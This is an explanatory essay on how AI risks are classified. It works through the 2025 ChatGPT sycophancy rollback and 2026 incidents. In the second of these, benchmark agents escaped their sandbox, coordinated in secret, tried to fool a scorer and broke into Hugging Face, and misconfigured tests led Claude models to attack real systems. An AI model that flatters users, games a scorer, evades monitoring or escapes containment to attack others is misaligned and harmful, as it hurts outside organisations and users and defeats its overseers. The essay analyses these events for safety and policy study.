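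Shah made the same complaint about "structural" that Krueger had made about "accident". He thought it suggested that the problem lay in the structure and that no specific person or organization was in the wrong. Krueger called this a good point but still thought "structural" often described reality better, because people who hear "accident" may conclude that developers just need to take more care, and may overlook the incentives that push them to take less. Shah's reading later appeared in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper that describes structural risks as harms from interactions between many people or systems "where no single agent is at fault".

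No replacement for "accident" satisfied everyone. Evan Murphy suggested "gross negligence" or "recklessness". Rob Bensinger replied that researchers who did not feel reckless would assume that such warnings did not apply to them. He thought the main problem with "accident" was that it sounded minor, since people use it for breaking a plate. Krueger's post includes a slide of legal terms for degrees of culpability, which offer finer distinctions than either word.

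### A disagreement about causes

Byrnes was still unsure whether he and Krueger disagreed about a word or about how a disaster would happen. Both were discussing artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work as well as people. As a test, Byrnes proposed taking any text that Krueger disliked, replacing "accident" with a phrase meaning an incident that the people running the AGI's code had not specifically wanted, and asking whether Krueger would still object.

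Krueger said he would. He again pointed to the word's connotation, since he thought people who use it often go on to argue as if nobody could have foreseen the event. He also said that even the longer phrase assumes one identifiable AGI run by one group of people, which he thought excluded many ways things could go wrong.

Byrnes was mainly concerned with a single team that tries to build a safe AGI and fails because it doesn't know how. He wanted researchers to work towards a kind of technical manual for building one safely. Krueger considered this an extremely ambitious goal and thought more researchers should work on less ambitious ones. Krueger also believed that countries and companies would find it easier to agree never to build AGI than to agree to wait until it was safe. Byrnes doubted that anyone could put off AGI forever, and if they couldn't, somebody would eventually need the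 manual.

This disagreement would remain even if everyone used the same vocabulary, and it affects what researchers should do. The manual would be enough if developers who know how to build a safe system can be relied on to do so, but not if competition leads them to cut corners. Evidence could come from how laboratories behave when a known safety measure would delay a release.

Krueger added a note explaining that he objected mainly to treating "accident" and "misuse" as the only two options. Byrnes agreed on this point and gave the example of two countries at war that each tell an AGI to win. Both systems do what their generals asked, and everyone dies in the crossfire. Byrnes would not call this an accident, because the systems followed their instructions, or misuse, because neither side was necessarily a bad actor.

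Bensinger described a case that seems to be both accident and misuse. Someone tries to use AI to become a dictator but cannot control the system, and it causes a catastrophe. He would call this an accident, because the would-be dictator's wishes made no difference to the outcome. By this reasoning, a disaster counts as misuse only if the system does what the bad actor wanted.

### One failure under eight schemes

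Later classifications mostly have more than two classes, and they differ in where they put the failures once grouped under "accident". A single example can be used to compare them. Suppose a hospital trains a system to shorten its waiting list. The system learns to remove patients who miss one phone call, and some of them are treated too late. This is reward hacking, because the list gets shorter without the hospital treating anyone sooner.

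Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside made one of the largest changes to the classification in 2023, in their overview of catastrophic AI risks. They used four classes: malicious use, an AI race, organizational risks and rogue AIs. They put accidents under organizational risks, where they discussed Three Mile Island and *Challenger* and recommended a better safety culture. They put systems that exploit flawed objectives, the main example from *Concrete Problems*, under rogue AIs. In effect, they used "accident" for the organizational failures that sociologists study.

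Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, listed accidents, arms races, misuse, misalignment and systemic risks in their 2025 essay on AI as a "normal technology". By "normal" they mean that AI is comparable to earlier inventions such as electricity. The term is unrelated to Perrow's normal accidents. One of their examples of misalignment is a robot that is told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible and takes the instruction so literally that it ignores traffic laws. They expect developers to catch such a system in early tests, long before anyone trusts it with important decisions.

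Google DeepMind's paper distinguishes misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. It classes a harm as misalignment if the AI system knows that the developer did not intend its action, and as a mistake if the system does not realize it is causing harm. The classes are meant to group risks that need similar remedies, and the paper's strategy focuses on misuse and misalignment. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) makes a similar distinction but keeps the word "accidents" for harms that nobody realized they were causing. It treats the gaming of objectives as misalignment.

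*The AI Risk Spectrum* also shows how awkward this boundary can be. One of its examples of an accident is the Mariner 1 spacecraft, which was lost because of a missing hyphen in its guidance code, and it warns that a single misplaced character could cause an AI accident too. If the hospital's programmer typed a plus sign instead of a minus sign, so that the system earned points for removing patients, that would presumably be an accident. If the programmer typed everything correctly but chose a poor measure, and the system learned to remove the same patients, that would be misalignment.

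Its other historical example is *Challenger*, which it attributes to a "missing" O-ring seal on what engineers intended to be a routine launch. The rings were actually in place, and several engineers had argued against launching. *Challenger* would probably not meet the book's definition of an accident, which also requires developers to have followed reasonable safety practices.

| Scheme | Classes | Where the hospital's failure belongs |
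|---|---|---|
| Amodei and colleagues, 2016 | Accidents, with security, abuse, privacy and fairness as related problems | Accident, from a wrong objective |
| Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019 | Accident and misuse, plus a structural perspective | Accident, but one should also ask why the hospital was under pressure to shorten its list |
| Arnold and Toner, 2021 | Accidents and misuse | Accident, from a specification failure |
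| Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023 | Malicious use, AI race, organizational risks, rogue AIs | Rogue AIs, if one goes by the mechanism |
| Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025 | Accidents, arms races, misuse, misalignment, systemic risks | Probably misalignment |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Misuse, misalignment, mistakes, structural risks | Misalignment if the system knew the hospital would object, otherwise a mistake |
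| *The AI Risk Spectrum*, 2025 | Misuse, misalignment, accidents and others | Misalignment |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Malicious use, malfunctions, systemic risks | Malfunction |

These entries apply each scheme's definitions to an invented case, and the schemes' authors might classify it differently. Google DeepMind's scheme is the hardest to apply because it depends on what the system knew. The boat in OpenAI's racing game did not know what its designers wanted, so its laps of the lagoon would be a mistake. A language model often does know, at least in part. In METR's tests, o3 usually reward hacked even after the prompt had asked it not to, and it would be hard to argue that it did not know its designers objected.

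### Mistakes that follow from mixing the schemes

Readers who apply one scheme's definitions to another can misunderstand what a laboratory is working on. Google DeepMind's strategy focuses on misuse and misalignment, and its misalignment class includes most of what *Concrete Problems* calls accidents. An official who learned the term from that paper might wrongly conclude that the company is neglecting accidents.

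The same confusion can make people seem more complacent than they are. Narayanan and Kapoor give developers and deployers the main responsibility for preventing accidents, and think market forces will often provide enough incentive. A reader using Karnofsky's definition would conclude that they would leave preventing a global catastrophe largely to the market. But Narayanan and Kapoor discuss that kind of catastrophe under misalignment, where they explain why they think it is much more speculative.

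Risk estimates are just as easy to misread when experts define "accident" differently. Suppose one expert, using the 2016 meaning, puts the chance of an AI catastrophe caused by an accident at 5%. Another counts misalignment separately, and puts accidents at 1% and misalignment at 4%. They agree about the total, but anyone who compares their figures for "accidents" will think they differ by a factor of five.

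People may also choose the wrong remedy. Hendrycks and his colleagues recommend a strong safety culture for organizational accidents. At the hospital, such a culture might encourage a clerk to report that patients were disappearing from the list, but the hospital would still need a better measure of its work. A better measure would not have fixed Uber's habit of not watching its recordings of operators.

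Perrow claimed that accidents are inevitable in complex, tightly coupled systems, and writers on organizational accidents often repeat the claim. This causes similar trouble, because a reader who takes the gaming of objectives to be an accident in the same sense will think it is inevitable too. But models differ widely on tests such as CheatBench, which suggests that developers have a lot of influence over gaming.

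One way around these problems is to classify each risk in several separate ways. Slattery and colleagues compiled the AI Risk Repository from 43 existing classifications containing 777 risks, according to *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of the Columbia Convening on openness and AI safety. They record whether a person or an AI system caused each risk, whether it was intentional, and whether it arose before or after deployment. They record the subject, such as privacy or misinformation, separately.

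The hospital's failure would then be a harm that an AI system caused unintentionally after deployment. This description is more informative than "accident", but it depends on whose intention counts. The hospital did not want its patients to lose their places, but the system may have removed them deliberately.

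## The flattering ChatGPT update of April 2025: a wrong objective and a release decision

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users, and withdrew it within days. The new version did well on the metrics OpenAI was watching, like the hypothetical hospital system that shortened its waiting list by dropping patients. OpenAI published *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* on 29 April and a longer explanation of what went wrong on 2 May. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a later investigation, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

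### Five days in April

The update changed GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day. Users complained almost at once. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that when someone jokingly proposed a cafe serving soggy cereal, ChatGPT answered that the idea had potential. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) describes a worse case, in which ChatGPT told a user it was proud of them after they claimed to have stopped taking medication and to hear radio signals through the walls.

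Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. All users had the update for about three days, and some had it for up to five.

OpenAI had expected the change to be subtle and did little to announce it. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that the company had improved "both intelligence and personality". OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* mentioned "subtle changes" that made the model "more proactive".

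### What changed in training

The first account gave one cause. OpenAI had "focused too much on short-term feedback", and GPT-4o had become "overly supportive but disingenuous" as a result. In the second account, three days later, OpenAI named several changes and was less sure how much each had mattered:

| Change | What OpenAI states | What it only suspects |
|---|---|---|
| Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings | The update added a reward signal based on them. | The ratings probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. |
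| Memory of a user's earlier conversations | Memory has made sycophancy worse in some cases. There is no evidence that it does so broadly. | It may have contributed. |
| Fresher data | The update included it. | It may have contributed. |
| All the changes together | Each had looked beneficial individually. | Together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. |

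OpenAI did not report retraining the model with one change left out at a time, which would have shown how much each change contributed. Other writers have stated OpenAI's guesses more firmly than OpenAI did. The Decoder's *What OpenAI wants to learn from its failed ChatGPT update* reported that memory had made the effect stronger, but OpenAI had said this only of some cases.

The ratings are the best evidence for a machine learning explanation. Someone who presses thumbs-up is judging how an answer seems at that moment, so a flattering answer can score well without being helpful. Georgetown Law classes this as reward hacking. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the teams that analyzed the update found that training had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. This finding is more definite than anything in OpenAI's second account, but the article does not explain how the teams reached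 it.

OpenAI's suggestion that several good changes combined badly sounds more like Perrow. But simple addition could produce the same result. Suppose the reward signals together give a frank answer 6 points more than a flattering one. Adding the users' ratings cuts this lead by 4 points, and some other change cuts it by 3. Either change alone leaves the frank answer ahead, by 2 or 3 points. With both, the lead is

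$$6 - 4 - 3 = -1,$$

and the flattering answer wins. Since training makes the higher-scoring answer more likely, the model could become much more flattering even though neither change had that effect alone.

These numbers are invented, and the real signals may have combined less simply. But an engineer who had measured how much each change favoured flattery could have predicted this result by adding up the effects, so it would not be a system accident. OpenAI's process was also loosely coupled, since the company could have postponed the release and did reverse it in about a day.

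### What the tests missed

Before releasing a new version, OpenAI runs it on fixed sets of questions about subjects such as mathematics and coding, and also tests its chat and personality. Safety tests can block a release, but at the time they mostly concerned harm by malicious users. In an A/B test, a small number of users try the new version, and OpenAI looks at their ratings, preferences and usage. Experienced staff also talk to the model to see whether anything seems wrong, a step the company calls a "vibe check".

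The new version generally did well on the fixed tests, and the A/B testers liked it. None of the tests required before release tracked sycophancy, even though the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave, included a rule against it. Anthropic, a rival company, had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.

The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this fault because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the update had also brought into training. If people give flattery high ratings, a model trained on those ratings will learn to flatter, and the test will then count the flattery as an improvement.

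OpenAI says that some expert testers in the vibe check thought the model "felt" slightly off. It says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during this testing, and some testers were more concerned about the model's tone and style. Employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries about a more specific objection. The Model Behavior team, which handles ChatGPT's tone, found the new version too eager to validate users and keep them talking. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if that discussion took place outside the formal testing. The difference matters because managers acting in good faith can more easily overrule vague unease than a warning about a specific defect.

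### The decision to release

OpenAI's managers released the update despite their own experts' doubts, because the numbers showed that users who had tried it liked it. OpenAI later described this decision as "the wrong call". Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, was overseeing the update, but neither OpenAI's account nor Hill and Valentino-DeVries's identifies who gave the final approval. Georgetown Law lists this among its open questions.

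These facts support an organizational explanation. The testers, like Roger Boisjoly on the night before the *Challenger* launch, had a judgment that they could not back with numbers. The product team had A/B test results showing, according to four employees, that users preferred the new version and were more likely to come back to it daily. By April 2025 the team was using the rate at which people returned to ChatGPT as an important measure of success.

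There may also have been some normalization of deviance. Altman wrote after the release that "the last couple of" updates had made GPT-4o too sycophantic, according to Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025), so at least one flattering version had already gone out without a crisis. But the published accounts don't show that engineers had examined the flattery in that version and accepted it, as NASA's engineers did with the damaged O-rings.

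### The four questions

The outcome departed from the intention OpenAI had written down in its Model Spec. It departed less clearly from what other people wanted, since the A/B testers got answers they liked and the product team got a version that people came back to.

*Which parts failed?* No part malfunctioned. The training procedure raised the reward, and the A/B test correctly showed that users liked the result. One could count the missing sycophancy test or the weights on the reward signals as failures. Testers doing the vibe check noticed a problem, but OpenAI released the update anyway.

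Some people knew of the hazard beforehand. A researcher had described the risk of "sycophant models" in 2021, and OpenAI's staff had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while". The staff apparently did not know how sycophantic this version was.

Giving less weight to users' ratings might have prevented the harm, and so might a test for sycophancy or a rule that let the expert testers stop a release.

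Nobody has published a measurement of how much harm the update caused. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, but they do not tie these to the version that lasted a few days. It seems likely that some users were harmed, given the number of people exposed. If the update hurt anyone, it fits the definition of an accident in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, because the behaviour was unintended and came at least partly from the objective.

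### Kroll and colleagues' argument

In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue that most work on AI safety focuses on the model when it should consider the whole organization around it. The title adapts *Unsafe at Any Speed*, Ralph Nader's 1965 book on the car industry. AUC is a common measure of model performance.

Kroll and colleagues distinguish components from systems. A model is a component, which engineers can test against a specification. The system also includes the people who choose the data and the objective, the managers who approve releases, the incentives they work under, and the users. Benchmarks and red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, both test the component. Alignment, the attempt to make a model pursue what people want, also works on the component. They accept that such work is necessary but argue that it cannot establish safety,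 which depends on how all the parts of the system affect one another. A better component can even make the system more harmful, as when more accurate recognition software makes surveillance more thorough.

The next part of the argument is historical. They find the same six conditions in disasters such as Chernobyl, *Challenger* and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, and in today's technology companies:

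- people underestimate risks or know only part of them
- incentives favour growth and deadlines
- everyone is always in a rush
- bad news is unwelcome
- managers assume that safe components make a safe system
- designers pass responsibility down to operators and users.

In AI companies they expect to see, among other signs, benchmark scores standing in for safety and safety reviewers who have no veto.

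Kroll and colleagues warn that a company cannot install a safety culture like software, and that appointing an official critic may achieve nothing if managers are free to ignore the critic. They say success depends on whether "the organization has agreed beforehand to treat this concern as decisive". Their example is site reliability engineering, the practice of keeping large internet services running. Engineers and managers agree in advance on how much failure they will tolerate, and if a service exceeds this "error budget", delaying new features becomes acceptable. Managers can often overrule the limit, but doing so is deliberately difficult and requires a postmortem, a written review of what went wrong. If a company has no interest of its own in such a commitment, Kroll and colleagues think outside forces such as regulation must impose it.

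They are less careful with Perrow. They cite him for an idea that Leveson and her colleagues thought his theory had overlooked, that a system can fail while every component works correctly. They also call it a misconception that disasters such as Three Mile Island come from unforeseeable interactions, and argue that people knew about the hazards and did not act. That argument contradicts Perrow's account of Three Mile Island, but it describes OpenAI's update well.

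### Did the component or the organization fail?

The update supports Kroll and colleagues on the release decision. OpenAI's experts could raise a concern, but the company had not agreed beforehand to treat it as decisive. Good results on the company's many tests made it easier to release a model that its staff distrusted.

The case gives less support to Kroll and colleagues' criticism of work on components, because the component itself was unsafe. GPT-4o broke OpenAI's own rules for its behaviour, often in a single reply, and a test of the model alone would probably have revealed this. They could answer that the lack of such a test was a fact about the organization. The objective was too, since people at OpenAI chose to train on users' ratings while the company was measuring how often users returned. Raji and Dobbe had made a similar point about the people and decisions behind the Tempe crash.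 But if the objective is part of the system, then alignment researchers who improve it are working on the system too, and the contrast between work on components and work on systems is weaker than Kroll and colleagues suggest.

### Better release rules without a better objective

Giving the expert testers a veto would have stopped this release. A critic proposed this in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, arguing that if the testers think something is wrong, the people who want to launch should have to convince them otherwise.

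But a veto by the testers would only have returned OpenAI to the previous version, from late March, which Altman also called too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI went back no further because it wanted to keep that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding. A veto only lets testers choose among the versions that training produces. If training keeps rewarding agreement, they have to catch every flattering version, including those that flatter more subtly than this one.

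OpenAI tried to replace GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) recounts that many users had become attached to the old model and complained, and that the company brought it back for paying customers. OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026, saying that fewer people were using it. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* cites a Wall Street Journal report that officials had also found the model's potential for harm difficult to contain.

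### A better objective without better release rules

A better objective might also have prevented the April update, and there is evidence that training can reduce sycophancy. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-5 cut sycophancy by more than two-thirds. Independent researchers have also found later models safer than GPT-4o or less likely to reinforce delusions.

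However, the release process was itself a kind of optimization. Engineers made many versions of GPT-4o, narrowed them to a handful that scored high for intelligence and safety, and tried these on users. One version stood out because users preferred it and returned to it. Even if the training reward had been neutral about flattery, some versions would probably have flattered more than others by chance, and the users' favourite would have tended to be one of those. To remove the bias, OpenAI would have had to change how it chose between versions as well as how it trained them.

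The next fault might also have nothing to do with flattery. OpenAI concedes that its tests "won't catch everything", and a company that overrules its testers when its metrics look good will be no better prepared for a problem it cannot yet measure.

OpenAI promised to change both its training objective and its release rules, but mostly the release rules. It would test for sycophancy before release, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a version early, and explain even small updates. Most importantly, it committed to blocking a launch over problems such as deception or personality even when the A/B results looked good. This is close to the advance agreement that Kroll and colleagues recommend. It also promised that the objective would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction, which might still reward flattery if people go on enjoying it. The critic of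 the second account noted that OpenAI had not promised to stop using thumbs-up ratings as a reward. In July 2025 Georgetown Law found that the company had published no technical details of its fixes and had not arranged independent verification.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 Turley told employees that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen". An attached memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. A tester who objected to a version that people came back to more often would then have been opposing progress towards that goal. Kroll and colleagues think a company's voluntary commitments are least reliable when safety conflicts with its business interests, as in this case, and that a regulator may have to enforce them.

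## The laboratory incidents of 2026: accident, attack or misconfiguration

After the ChatGPT update that flattered users, OpenAI promised rules for what it released to customers. Those rules did not cover internal tests, during which its models did harm in July 2026. OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well several models could exploit software flaws. The AI agents taking the test escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers.

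OpenAI did not want this to happen, and nobody directed the agents to do it. But the agents were working towards a goal, and hundreds of them cooperated, so neither meaning of "accident" describes the event well.

### Who found out, and when

The break-in lasted from 11 to 13 July, according to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August. Agents ran code on Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face said the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets that seemed connected to ExploitGym or a similar benchmark, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*.

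Hugging Face stopped the intrusion itself. On 16 July it announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it and that it had reported the attack to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. It did not know whose agent it was. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the intruder had affected any of OpenAI's data.

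On 19 July a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its research systems. On 20 July its staff linked this activity to the break-in, and on 21 July the company announced its involvement, eight days after the break-in had ended.

### What the agents were after

OpenAI allowed two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, to spend six days at the company investigating the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

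An agent passes an ExploitGym task by retrieving a hidden piece of data called a flag. Some tasks were impossible because the benchmark's developers had unintentionally included software flaws that nobody can exploit. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other.

The agents soon worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained each flag, so they started looking for ways to fool it. Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. OpenAI's version of the test did not check how the agents obtained the flags.

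Other accounts describe the aim differently. Hugging Face's investigators thought the agents were looking for the benchmark's solutions, and OpenAI describes the break-in as an attempt to find or steal them. Wijk and colleagues have more detailed evidence, because they studied the agents' messages and about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning. However, they had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

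It is also uncertain whether an agent's written reasoning reveals what drives its behaviour. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026), an analysis based on criminology, treats such reasoning as an account the agent gives, not as proof of a motive, and uses words like "believed" only to report what an agent wrote.

Even with that caution, the agents' reasoning is striking. Wijk and colleagues followed 533 agents that had been communicating for at least four hours before the attack, and more than 90% quickly joined it. Many wrote that joining was outside their task or unethical but would help the other agents. A few refused.

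### What OpenAI had already noticed

Wijk and colleagues had agreed not to examine OpenAI's safeguards or its response, so most of what is known about the organizational causes comes from the company itself. Its report describes several warnings:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and gaining internet access without permission.
- On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were communicating this way. The on-call responders advised that nobody needed to stop the run.
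- On 5 July, after the agents' activity had made a shared internal service crash, staff found that somebody had gained administrator-level control of it. They made repairs and resumed the tests on 7 July.

The leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the message board or understand its significance. The agents set up a new one on 8 July.

OpenAI had switched off some safeguards so the tests would show what the models could do. Its monitoring of models' reasoning had mostly covered internal coding work. The company says its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. It also admits that such behaviour does not always "fit neatly within traditional safety or security incident categories", and that responding to it takes several specialist teams. That may help explain why the warnings went no further.

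Lemieux and Abouzeid call the weeks between the first messages in May and the July outage an incubation period, the sociologist Barry Turner's term for a time when warnings accumulate and nobody recognizes them. OpenAI's staff seem to have treated their warnings as separate technical problems, whereas the *Challenger* engineers had recognized theirs and accepted them.

### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

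Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models reached real organizations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. According to Lemieux and Abouzeid, one outside partner had built all four exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 systems installed. The partner's mistake had removed the same protection from all four exercises, much as the failure of one shared component can disable several parts of a plant.

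In July Anthropic blamed the test software and the way people had run it more than the models' alignment, in part because the models had written that they were in a simulation. Nobody disputed which models had acted, but in September Anthropic changed its explanation of why, concluding that their reasoning had been biased towards the belief that they were in a simulation.

The misconfiguration was necessary for the incidents, but it doesn't fully explain them. One model stopped when it recognized a real company. When Anthropic repeated the tests, Mythos 5 acted harmfully in about 80% of runs and newer models in about 30%.

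For comparison, Britain's AI Security Institute deliberately gave agents internet access in its own tests. In 10 of 122 runs, the agents did things the institute had not authorized, including creating false identities to persuade a software maintainer to accept malicious code. Some of the prompts were faulty, but agents with correct instructions sometimes behaved the same way.

It is hard to tell how common such incidents are. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported in July that only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed containment failures, while Google DeepMind, Meta and others had not. KQED noted that a company's silence does not mean that nothing happened. By October, *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026) was comparing incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

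### Why both definitions come under strain

Read literally, the definition of "accident" in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* covers the Hugging Face break-in, because the behaviour was harmful, OpenAI did not intend it, and it came partly from training. OpenAI found that, while it was training the main model involved, agents had increasingly probed systems outside their tasks and had sometimes earned rewards for doing so.

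The robot in the 2016 paper breaks a vase because its objective does not mention vases, whereas many of the agents wrote that attacking Hugging Face was out of bounds and then did it anyway. The definition covers both cases, but Google DeepMind's distinction between mistakes and misalignment would separate them. The difference mattered less to Hugging Face, since an intruder had broken in with stolen credentials either way.

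Perrow's definition fits in some respects. The agents affected one another in ways OpenAI had not planned, and Wijk and colleagues think the agents together achieved things that none could have achieved alone. OpenAI blames a "rare and unexpected confluence of events" that combined impossible tasks, models that kept working on them for a long time, and messages from other agents. This sounds like a system accident, although Perrow observed that owners like to call an accident unique.

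But the tests were not tightly coupled, since responders could have stopped the run on 27 June and the tests could have stayed off after 5 July. The case is closer to Reason's organizational accident, because OpenAI had time to act but its staff did not recognize what was happening. In an experiment described in *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026), agents that could not finish their tasks again asked for help on a channel nobody had assigned to them, which suggests that the first step was not a freak event.

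The agents also strain Reason's picture of layered defences, whose weaknesses line up only by chance. Suppose there are three safeguards, and each fails to stop one random disturbance in 100. If the failures are independent, the chance that a disturbance gets past all three is

$$\left(\frac{1}{100}\right)^3 = \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000}.$$

Now suppose an agent can retry each safeguard, with the same 1-in-100 chance each time, and keeps its progress after getting past one. On average it needs 100 attempts per safeguard, or 300 in total. Agents that share what they learn could divide up this work. The numbers are invented, but this example shows why a combination that would be a rare coincidence in a power plant may be likely when agents are searching for it.

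Lemieux and Abouzeid suggest a different explanation, based on the sociologist Robert Merton's theory that people under pressure to reach a goal but without a legitimate way to reach it may turn to an illegitimate one. The theory fits the impossible tasks well. However, the two authors chose their cases from publicly reported incidents in which agents had broken rules, so they cannot say how often agents in the same position follow the rules. They acknowledge that their analysis shows only that the theory is plausible.

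### Incident, attack, breach or rogue agent

OpenAI first announced an "unprecedented cyber incident", according to *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), an Associated Press story in Broadband Breakfast. The word "incident" leaves open whether anyone was at fault. OpenAI later described the agents' actions as "misaligned", which suggests the fault lay in how the models behaved. Lemieux and Abouzeid object that "misaligned" keeps attention on the developer and its models, and away from others whose defences failed. For example, Hugging Face's security system detected the intrusion but did not alert the company's on-call staff.

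Wijk and colleagues call the event an attack, a word that describes what the agents did to Hugging Face without implying that OpenAI wanted it. Hugging Face's chief executive said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, told KQED that people would probably call the same actions cyber-espionage if a foreign state had carried them out.

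Alabama's attorney general, in *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), called the event a "data breach". People often use "breach" when an organization has failed to protect its data, which here would be Hugging Face, but Alabama was investigating OpenAI's lack of oversight. In a joint letter with other states, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) described a "multi-day hacking intrusion".

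The press often used the word "rogue", and Willison (2026), a programmer's blog, quotes an executive at the cloud company Modal who blamed a "rogue agent" for using one of its customers' systems. The word makes the agent sound like a disobedient employee, and can make the developer seem like another victim. Some journalists were more cautious, and LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) puts the word in quotation marks.

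When Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI on 16 November, he dismissed "science fiction fantasies of rogue AI systems run amok" and called the attack the predictable result of a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that his office also called the attack "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI had called it a "warning shot" and stressed that no human directed the agents' actions.

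Both could be right, because an event can be foreseeable even if nobody ordered it. OpenAI answered the lawsuit by saying that it was being singled out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory had identified. This may be a fair objection to the choice of defendant, but it weakens any argument that the problem was unforeseeable. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, and had publicly reported only 27 of these incidents. No court has tested these claims, and the figure does not mean that there were 80 successful attacks.

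Few of these people called the event an accident. Willison came closest by filing it under "accidental cyberattacks". The phrase captures the difficulty because "accidental" describes OpenAI's intent and "cyberattack" describes what its agents did.

### What official definitions count

Official definitions of accidents and incidents mostly avoid the question of intent by looking at outcomes. They differ in how much harm they require:

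| Term and source | What it turns on | Does it cover the Hugging Face case? |
|---|---|---|
| "Accident", in the international rules for investigating aircraft accidents | Outcome. Between boarding and disembarking, someone dies or is seriously injured, or the aircraft is badly damaged or missing. | No, since it covers only aviation. |
| "AI incident", from the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries | Outcome. The development, use or malfunction of AI leads to harm to people, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. | Probably |
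| "AI hazard", also from the OECD | Possible outcome. An event involving AI could plausibly lead to an AI incident. | Yes, for the warnings before the break-in |
| "Serious incident", in the EU AI Act | Outcome. An incident or malfunction leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations. | Probably not |
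| "Critical safety incident", in California's SB 53 | Mostly outcome, such as death or injury from a loss of control. One category instead covers models that deceive their developers. | Probably not |

Under the aviation definition, an intentional crash can count as an accident. In 2015 a co-pilot deliberately flew a Germanwings airliner into a mountain in the French Alps, killing all 150 people aboard, and the French investigators called it an accident in the title of their final report. The rules exclude injuries that people inflict on themselves or each other, but the destruction of the aircraft was enough to meet the definition. Like the NTSB, investigators working under these rules do not assign blame, so they can call a crash an accident without excusing anyone.

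The OECD's definition of an AI incident covers internal testing because it includes the development of AI systems. Copying private code could count as harm to property or as a violation of intellectual property rights. The OECD's definition of a hazard would have given OpenAI's staff a name for what they saw on 27 June, before anyone outside the company was harmed, and a reason to record it.

The EU AI Act sets a higher bar, and it generally excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The main model in the break-in was an internal prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release. The exclusion is less clear for the other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also a commercial product. But the harm that Hugging Face reported doesn't seem serious enough to meet the Act's bar, unless the agents also took personal data in a way that breached fundamental-rights obligations.

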